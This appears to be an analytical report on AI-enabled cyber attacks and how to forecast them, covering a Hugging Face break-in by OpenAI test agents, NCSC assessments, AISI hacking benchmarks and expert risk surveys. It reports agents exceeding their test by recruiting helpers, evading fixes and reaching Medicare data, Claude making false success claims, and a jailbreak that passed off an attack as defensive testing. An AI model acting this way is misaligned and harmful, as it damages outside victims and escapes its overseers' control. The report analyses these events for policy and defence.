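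AI agents can make an attack harder to attribute. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack but couldn't tell from them whose agents were responsible. The company considered a commercial model with its restrictions removed and a freely downloadable one, and neither guess pointed to a developer's own test. Attribution can also become easier, because a developer has records of its agents' actions and, unlike a criminal, may be willing to share them. An investigator who suspects an AI agent should therefore ask the large developers early, which requires a contact at each of them who can search those records quickly.

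Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

Legal responsibility is less settled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent accessed the Medicare data without breaking any current law. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate, for the narrower reason that nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has considered the question. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case. One is to consider a new offence for developers who fail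 to take reasonable measures to prevent a model from causing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Under such an offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate, but not that anybody intended a break-in.

It would be hard to decide which precautions are reasonable during a test of hacking ability. A safeguard that makes the model refuse would defeat the purpose of the test, but monitoring that alerts a person needn't interfere with it. OpenAI said in its August technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. A court might reasonably expect a developer to keep at least such monitoring on during a test.

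Australia also plans to make companies report such incidents, under legislation it intends to introduce in 2027. Reporting has been voluntary until now, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament when they said they would welcome a legal duty, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's conduct suggests the duty would matter most when the victim doesn't know about the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection, when Hugging Face had already gone public. It took 29 days to disclose the Medicare case, in which the victim knew nothing. The government hasn't said how long companies will have to report, but those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

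### Is this a new kind of threat?

Some security specialists see little new here. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The security company Elastic called the attackers' path through Hugging Face "familiar" and said its existing detection rules already cover such behaviour. Elastic sells those rules, but many human break-ins do follow the stages it lists, from a malicious file to stolen credentials to other machines. Kwon said the breaches in Australia were "not super sophisticated". On this view, OpenAI ran dangerous software in a poorly secured test, and better isolation and quicker reactions would have prevented the harm.

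OpenAI concluded that the July attack was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their makers didn't intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Ordinary malware in a badly secured laboratory wouldn't have recruited 700 helpers or looked for a new route when someone closed the old one, as these agents did. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Better isolation would have to withstand such persistence, and OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only a few days.

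A company needs the same updates, access limits and alarms whoever the intruder is, so the sceptics are largely right about how companies should protect their own servers. They are less convincing about governments, because OpenAI decided how securely to run its tests, but Hugging Face, which had no say, had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure. Even if better test security is all that is needed, someone other than the developer has a reason to check that it is in place.

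## Britain's official assessments of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 comes from its series of three assessments of AI and cyber attacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, came out in November 2026. Enough time has passed to compare many of the earlier judgements with events.

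### Who writes them

A team of intelligence analysts called NCSC Assessment writes the series, drawing on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The minister Pat McFadden said the government was declassifying the 2025 assessment when he presented it at a conference, according to Tech Monitor. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so its analysts may know of attacks that victims never made public. But they publish only their conclusions, so readers can't check the intelligence behind them.

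The NCSC's job is also to persuade organisations to spend more on security, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But it wasn't especially alarmist at first. In January 2024 Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary, not revolutionary" (Computer Weekly, *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*).

The 2024 assessment covered only attacks that use AI and expressly left out threats to AI tools. It also assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the period. The 2025 assessment added attacks on AI systems and replaced that assumption with the statement that "Technical surprise is likely."

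### From phrases to percentages

Most of the judgements use phrases from the probability yardstick. Its percentage ranges have gaps between them, which keeps neighbouring phrases distinct.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table uses the midpoint of each range:

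| Phrase | Range | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0.95 | below 0.001 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | below 0.001 | 0.95 |

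Because the error is squared, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If an analyst believes the probability is *q* but writes *p*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. An analyst who believes 30% but writes "remote chance" to sound decisive raises her expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.29.

### The judgements and what happened

These are the main dated judgements from the first two assessments. The verdicts on the 2025 judgements are provisional because the period they cover may run to the end of 2027.

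| Made | Judgement | Phrase | Evidence since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | The NCSC reported later in 2024 that criminals were using AI this way | Probably right, but nobody has measured AI's share |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | The best-documented early case dates from September 2025 | Right, on public evidence |
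| January 2024 | AI will help capable attackers only minimally to move through a network | None | A state-linked group used AI for this in September 2025 | Probably too low |
| May 2025 | AI will shorten the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which was already down to days | Almost certain | In 2026 attackers' AI systems built attacks within hours of a fix | Right |
| May 2025 | AI will help skilled attackers find and use zero-days | Highly likely | Google reported an AI-developed zero-day in May 2026 | Right |
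| May 2025 | Attackers will use AI systems as an additional way in | Almost certain | The LiteLLM thefts of 2026 | Right about AI software, with few known victims of prompt injection |
| May 2025 | AI will mostly enhance existing techniques, not create new ones | Highly likely | Most intrusions in 2026 still began in familiar ways | Right so far |
| May 2025 | More states and criminals will gain access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | Criminals adopted the free tool ARTEX in 2026 | Right |
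| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | The Hugging Face break-in and a case Google reported in November 2026 | Disputed |

The NCSC supplied some of this evidence itself. Its claim about criminals in 2024 comes from that year's annual review (NCSC (2024)), so the agency was in effect judging its own forecast. Its incident counts are also hard to interpret. It recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in its 2024 review and 204 a year later, but only 80 in the year to August 2026, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin (2026)). It is hard to attribute both a doubling and a fall by more than half to AI. The counts also depend on what victims report and how the agency classifies it.

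Attackers do exploit known flaws sooner, as the analysts judged they would. The analysts also expected more attacks on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fixes, but that increase has not clearly happened. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match. The rise may simply be delayed, or attackers may already have had more usable flaws than they needed.

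There is stronger evidence that attackers still mostly use old techniques. In the latest annual review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, stolen or misused accounts, flaws in public-facing applications, or flaws in remote-access services. These figures don't show whether AI wrote the phishing emails or found the flaws, so they are better evidence that AI hasn't created many new techniques than that it has improved the old ones.

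The 2025 assessment deserves some credit for its judgement about AI systems. It listed direct and indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply chain attacks as methods that already worked, about a month before EchoLeak became public. It also predicted that attackers would use a compromised AI system to reach the systems around it. TeamPCP did something close to this when it used LiteLLM to collect passwords and cloud keys.

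### What the 2024 analysts got wrong

The 2024 assessment included a table estimating how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. The largest gain would be for novices writing deceptive messages, though they would start from a low base. There was a "realistic possibility" that AI would help the most capable states with malware. No class would get more than minimal help with lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others in the same network.

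The analysts based this partly on who had access to training data. They thought that advanced uses would depend on training AI with good examples of attacks, and that only a few states might have enough malware to do this, which would have limited the most dangerous uses to those states.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code that September to attack about 30 organisations. The group connected this commercial programming agent mostly to freely available security tools and had it move through networks with stolen credentials, so it did not need to train its own model.

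By 2025 the analysts had partly changed their view. They expected most groups to adapt commercial and freely available models, but still thought only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that even Russian attackers were retraining open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

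### Partial and full automation

The 2025 judgement on automation is the most interesting to test because the analysts were forecasting that something would probably not happen. They wrote that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027 and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". They also expected attackers to keep automating parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or altering malware to avoid detection.

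The GTG-1002 attack was close to fully automated. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested attacks, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

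People still made the main decisions, perhaps four to six in each attack. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic called these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It published few technical details that outsiders could verify, but if its account is right, the campaign fits the NCSC's judgement, because a person who does 10% of the work is still in the loop if the attack can't continue without them.

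The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 doesn't contradict the judgement either. Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it is one part of an attack, and the NCSC had expected AI to contribute most to that part. An attacker still has to choose a victim, use the exploit, and do something with the access.

Other cases from 2026 show how fast attackers were automating, but they don't prove that people were no longer involved. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reported a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. "Support" could mean anything from searching for exposed servers to running the whole attack.

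The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with the judgement, because the attack was automated from end to end. OpenAI's staff had started a test, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target or directed the agents once they were inside.

One defence of the NCSC's assessment is that the attack wasn't "advanced", a word the analysts didn't define. Elastic found the attackers' path familiar, and a good human team could probably have followed it, but hundreds of agents cooperated to run commands on dozens of servers, which most criminals couldn't have managed. A better defence is that the NCSC was writing about skilled attackers who use AI, not about agents that attack without orders. On that reading, the nearest case is one Google reported in November 2026, in which attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws, though people may still have picked the victims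 and handled what was stolen.

The wording favours the critics in one respect, because the analysts judged the *development* of such attacks unlikely. A single demonstration would therefore count as the event happening, whether or not criminals could repeat it. I think this has probably happened. If so, the penalty is 0.49 at the midpoint of "unlikely", and between 0.42 and 0.56 across the range.

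If an independent judge decided that nothing so far counts, the forecast would remain open, but "to 2027" could mean until 1 January or 31 December of that year. Unless a qualifying attack proves the NCSC wrong first, the forecast can't be settled until the period ends.

A penalty of 0.49 wouldn't mean that the analysts had reasoned badly, because events with a 30% probability should happen about three times in ten. The first two assessments used the word "unlikely" in only two dated judgements, and the other one, that advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, appears to have been right. Two cases are too few to tell whether the NCSC was unlucky or underestimated AI.

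### Easy questions and good scores

The judgement on automation wasn't among the key judgements at the top of the assessment, the part busy readers are most likely to see. The key judgements contain seven statements with probability phrases, of which five are "almost certain", one is "highly likely" and one is a "realistic possibility".

A forecaster can get a good average score from such statements without knowing much. Suppose she calls nine events almost certain and a tenth unlikely, and all ten happen. Her average penalty is about 0.05, far better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time, yet she was wrong on the only question in real doubt. Answering 50% to that question alone would have lowered her average to about 0.03. Comparing her with other forecasters on the same questions would reveal this, but there is no such comparison for the NCSC's questions.

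Many of the statements are also too vague to score. The analysts called it almost certain that AI would "continue to make elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient". No plausible outcome would have made this false, since one slightly better phishing tool would be enough to make it true. A penalty below 0.001 for this judgement would therefore mean very little.

The analysts saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences stayed the same or lagged behind. Scoring this forecast fairly would require measuring the systems' vulnerability in 2025 and again in 2027, then deciding whether defences had lagged. If defences had kept up, the forecast wouldn't apply.

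"Technical surprise is likely" can't be scored either, because almost any new development could count as a surprise. The warning is still useful, since most surprises in AI would help attackers do more. That makes the 30% estimate for full automation less reliable and the 97.5% estimate for faster exploitation of known flaws more reliable.

There are good reasons to publish vague judgements. A minister deciding whether to fund better defences may only need to know that attacks are getting faster, and precise forecasts could reveal what an intelligence agency knows. The NCSC could still add a few precise questions about public events, such as how soon the first known attack follows the release of a fix.

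### What changed in November 2026

The NCSC published its assessment to 2028 alongside its annual review on 3 November, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In the review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, the services a country can't do without. Ransomware locks victims' computers or data until they pay. The NCSC also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then.

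The ransomware judgement gives a type of attack, a class of victim and a date, so it is much more specific than the 2025 warning that critical systems might become more vulnerable. The two judgements concern different events and the later one has an extra year, so the change from "realistic possibility" to "highly likely" (about 45% to 85% at the midpoints) does not mean that the danger nearly doubled.

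In a speech in June 2026, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the agency thought attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A year earlier, the agency had been almost certain that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. The lower probability may only reflect the words "at scale", but without a number for "scale", readers can't tell whether the NCSC had become more or less worried.

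Other parts of the NCSC's view hardly changed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, it considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. Horne said that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" and blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency also thinks defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems and can change them, but only if they invest. Successful attacks could still become more common, because organisations that don't invest would lose that advantage.

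### How the probability got lost

Reports of the ransomware judgement lost much of the yardstick's precision. techUK reported that such an attack would "likely" happen, which means 55–75% on the yardstick. The headline of ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) left out the uncertainty altogether. The NCSC's own press office also left it out of the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), which described Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

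"Highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that the attack won't happen. If it doesn't, people who read only the headlines may think the agency raised a false alarm. The headlines also referred to attacks in general instead of one ransomware attack, and it is easier to find examples of attacks in general.

### How bold is the ransomware forecast?

Critical infrastructure is attacked so often that a probability of 85% may be easy to reach. Hostile states carried out about 200 attacks on British infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, and over the past year they were behind three quarters of all such attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. If the same share applied to those five months, criminals and others carried out about 67 attacks, or 13 a month.

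At that rate there would be about 338 more attacks by the end of 2028. If each independently had a 1 in 200 chance of being a ransomware attack that uses AI-powered malware, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.995³³⁸, or about 82%. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and many of the attacks counted are probably minor, but the calculation shows that the forecast could come true even if AI-powered ransomware remained rare.

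If "by 2028" means by 1 January of that year, there is time for only about 182 attacks. The same calculation then gives a probability of 60%, which is "likely" rather than "highly likely" on the yardstick.

Anthony Young, who runs the infrastructure security company Bridewell, said the two-year warning "feels generous", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. His company sells protection against such attacks, but he could easily be right if "AI-powered malware" includes any malicious program that a model helped to write. Such an attack may already have happened without anyone noticing how the criminals wrote their code.

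A stricter definition would require the malware to use a model while it runs. LameHug, a program that Ukrainian authorities linked to Russian military hackers, did this by having a language model generate its commands. Investigators can find evidence of requests to the model in network logs or in the program itself, whereas finished code may reveal little about who or what wrote it.

A forecast that outsiders could score would settle these points in advance. For example, it might give an 85% probability that, by 31 December 2028, a British agency will publicly confirm that ransomware disrupted a hospital, airport, power company or water company and used an AI model while running. The right probability could be well below 85%, because confirmation would require the victim to let investigators examine the malware and the agency to publish their findings.

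## Three attempts to put numbers on future attacks

The NCSC's analysts express their judgements in phrases that stand for ranges of probability. Other forecasters try to calculate a figure by extending a measured trend in AI's hacking skills, training a program on records of past attacks, or asking experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured.

### Extending the trend in hacking skills

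The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks models' hacking skills through their cyber time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of the hacking tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the working time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the procedure:

1. AISI collects self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a test website or working out what a program does without its source code. Human experts have done more than a third of the tasks against the clock, and AISI uses experts' estimates for the rest.
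2. A model attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each.
3. From the model's success rates on short and long tasks, AISI estimates the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.
4. AISI does this for the best models of each period and fits an exponential curve to their horizons.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon is *H* today and grows exponentially, doubling every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

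In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason step by step before they answer. Over two years, doubling every 8 months gives 8-fold growth, while doubling every 4.7 months gives about 34-fold growth. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours in the first case and nine hours in the second.

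Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit.

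Other researchers have measured similar trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, which overlap with hacking but are broader.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 5-fold |
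| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| The same, with any one model left out | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 28-fold to 58-fold |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | more than 50-fold |

All of these researchers found rapid growth, but the highest two-year figure is about ten times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. A forecaster who includes the slower years before 2024 assumes that they still help predict the future, and no statistical test can settle whether they do.

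The token budget also affects the result. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, so an attacker who pays for more tokens could be that far ahead of the published curve. AISI keeps its limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It also says that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

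### Attacks on simulated companies

A model that can solve separate tasks may still fail to combine them into an attack, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and represents a small, undefended network in which the attacker already has a foothold. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved. A developer can thus improve a model's hacking skills considerably without releasing it under a new name.

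AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. The target is a stored form of the research section's administrator password that an intruder could use to log in. AISI chose not to plant a route to it.

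AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had found their own way through. The figures come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
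|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, but only for this network and these conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onward. A badly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they began further in than AISI had intended, though without any passwords. The results therefore show what the models could do once inside the network, but are little evidence of whether they could break in.

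Other features of the test made it harder than a typical real attack. Zero Energy had no forgotten old machines and no employees to deceive. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results.

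### What live defenders would add

The Zero Energy network had no security team monitoring it. A real team might notice the intruder, disconnect machines and change passwords, so an attacker would have to finish first. By the same calculation as for a slow theft of model weights, a team that finds half of all intruders within 24 hours would catch one who needs 42.6 hours about 71% of the time, but one who needs 15.4 hours only about 36% of the time. The difference in speed between the two Astra models didn't affect their success in the test, but it could matter a great deal against a live team. This assumes that the faster model's activity is no more noticeable, which AISI's test wasn't designed to measure.

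Defenders can also set traps. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports an experiment by the security company Horizon3, in which 21 AI models fell for decoys such as fake login details 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. If those rates apply to each decoy independently, two decoys would expose 95% of AI attackers and 60% of human ones. Real decoys aren't independent, because an attacker who recognises one will probably recognise the next. Another security company, Ensign InfoSecurity, found that all ten models it tested could break into a system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently.

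Both companies sell security services, and both published their results before AISI reported on the Astra models. The finding that models are weak at later stages may be out of date, since Zero Energy consisted mostly of later stages. The tendency to fall for decoys could last longer if it comes from training on public security data, as Horizon3's chief executive believes, but developers could also train models to avoid decoys. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which would show how much of the models' success depends on not facing any.

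### Learning from past attacks

A forecaster can also study past attacks instead of what models can do. Ernesto Damiani and colleagues at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi built an AI system that forecasts the volume of different types of cyber attack up to three years ahead. According to Khalifa University's *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike*, they had to train the system to account for when each event in its data happened, so that it could learn how attacks change over time and project that pattern into the future.

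The researchers back-tested the system by starting it from a point five years earlier, having it forecast the next three years, and comparing its forecasts with what had happened. The forecast volumes were within 10% of the real ones.

How impressive that is depends on how well a much simpler method would have done. If ransomware attacks had stayed at about 1,000 a year, repeating the previous year's figure would also have given a forecast within 10%. If they had jumped from 1,000 to 3,000, a forecast of 2,800 would have been an achievement. A single overall error figure doesn't distinguish these cases, so a fair test would compare the system with the simple method for each type of attack, especially those that changed suddenly.

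Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that counted 11,497 cyber incidents worldwide between October 2023 and March 2025, along with a forecast of 1,782 to 2,080 incidents per quarter through 2026. The past incidents average 1,916 per quarter, which is near the middle of the forecast range. The forecast may turn out to be right, but simply averaging the past incidents would have given a similar figure.

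Khalifa University's back-test can't show how well the system forecasts attacks on AI agents. The paper came out in 2025, so a test that started five years earlier would have covered roughly 2020 to 2022, when almost no company had an assistant that could read and send email. The system learns from the history of each type of attack, so it has nothing to learn from when a type is new. It might still help with attacks on AI that use methods with a long history, such as stolen passwords.

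A back-test is also easier to pass than a real forecast, because researchers who already know what happened may choose the version of their system that fits it best, even if they keep the test data out of the training. Comparing forecasts made in 2025 with later attacks would give stronger evidence, but a three-year forecast can't be fully checked until 2028. So far, the 2026 attacks on AI systems can help measure the system's accuracy only if its forecasts included a category for them.

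### Why attacks on AI have no good base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. To estimate the base rate of attacks on AI office assistants, a forecaster would need to know how many attacks there were, how many assistants were in use, and how many attacks went unnoticed. The public databases contain little of this information.

Krawczyk and colleagues examined several databases, including the AI Vulnerability Database, which listed 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports of concrete problems. Of the reports, 5 dated from 2022, 3 from 2023 and 2 from 2025. These counts probably depend on when volunteers had time to submit reports, so the lack of reports from 2024 is poor evidence that the problem disappeared that year. At least one of the reports has nothing to do with attackers. It describes a model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending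 on which country the sentence named.

The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but it collects every kind of harm involving AI. Its cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error. Contributors can record whether the harm was intentional, but they often leave that optional field blank, so researchers have to read the reports one by one to count attacks. One study that drew on this database and on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, found 89 real-world attack scenarios. Image-recognition models were among the most frequent targets, so the study offers little guidance on assistants that read email.

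Even if the records were complete, they would contain too few cases to estimate a rate precisely. Suppose that four AI agents broke into outside companies last year and that such break-ins happen independently at a steady average rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about one to about ten a year. Someone who planned for four could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The rate is also unlikely to stay steady while companies are starting to use more agents every month.

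Records of ordinary cyber attacks are far more plentiful, but the totals depend heavily on what the collector counts. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a second dataset with 77,623 attack records from 14 months, or about 5,500 a month. The dataset with 11,497 incidents averages about 640 a month. The difference arises because the larger dataset includes spam and other routine threats, not because attacks fell between the two periods. A base rate from one dataset would therefore be useless to someone who needs the other.

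### Multiplying experts' estimates

When records are missing, forecasters can divide a risk into parts and ask experts to estimate each one. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published work of this kind in 2025. In its simplest form, such a risk model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = number of attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

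In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. Of their 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. If experts think AI will raise the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 20 and the success rate to 3%, then 90 of 3,000 attempts succeed and the expected loss is $90 million. Together, these three modest increases multiply the loss by 4.5.

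Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three changed factors may be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be eight times too high or too low. The true figure could then be anywhere from about $11 million to $720 million. At the low end, the loss would be smaller than before AI.

These extremes require all three errors to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and a factor of two marks the 95% range for each, the 95% range for the result is narrower, from about $27 million to $299 million. But the errors may well be related, because an expert who overestimates how quickly criminals learn to use AI would probably also overestimate the number of groups, the number of attempts and the success rate. Asking more experts doesn't solve this if they all follow the same news.

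An average also leaves out how the losses are distributed. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $100,000 and 1% cost $90 million, which still averages about $1 million. In a year with 90 successful attacks, there is a 40% chance that none costs $90 million, and the total is $9 million. Otherwise the total is about $99 million or more. A government that set aside the expected loss of $90 million would therefore have either far too much or too little.

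Such a model is more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting the total loss. If a measure halves the success rate, it halves the expected loss, whatever the other factors are. That saves $45 million a year if the expected loss is $90 million, and more than $5 million if it is $11 million. A measure that costs $1 million would therefore be worthwhile across the whole range. If it cost $30 million, it would be worthwhile only if the expected loss without it exceeded $60 million, so the decision would depend on where in the range the true figure lies.

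### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

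One of the 24 risks covered the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, or 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. 27% of the experts named it among their top three concerns, more than named any other risk.

The 21% covers cyber attacks together with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The experts didn't divide their estimate among these, so it doesn't show how likely they thought a cyber catastrophe was. Attacks on AI systems mostly belong in a separate category for AI's security vulnerabilities. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions.

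If the catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the nine-percentage-point reduction in risk from precautions would be worth an expected $9 billion over the five years. But the survey described the precautions in one sentence, so one expert may have imagined better passwords and another an international treaty. The reduction therefore can't be attributed to any particular policy that a government could adopt.

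Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as expert belief, not measured frequencies. The participants were AI risk specialists with no demonstrated forecasting record, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Earlier studies found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The researchers note that their results were broadly within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. For a 21% estimate, that means the true figure could be about 2%, which might justify a very different budget.

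### When experts expect too little

Experts may overestimate catastrophes and still underestimate how fast AI improves. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it at the first opportunity. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

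This mistake was part of a pattern. Models' hacking skills grew faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A forecaster who makes full use of the available evidence should expect to revise downward about as often as upward. One who keeps having to revise upward could have seen, after the first few times, that the next forecast was probably too low as well.

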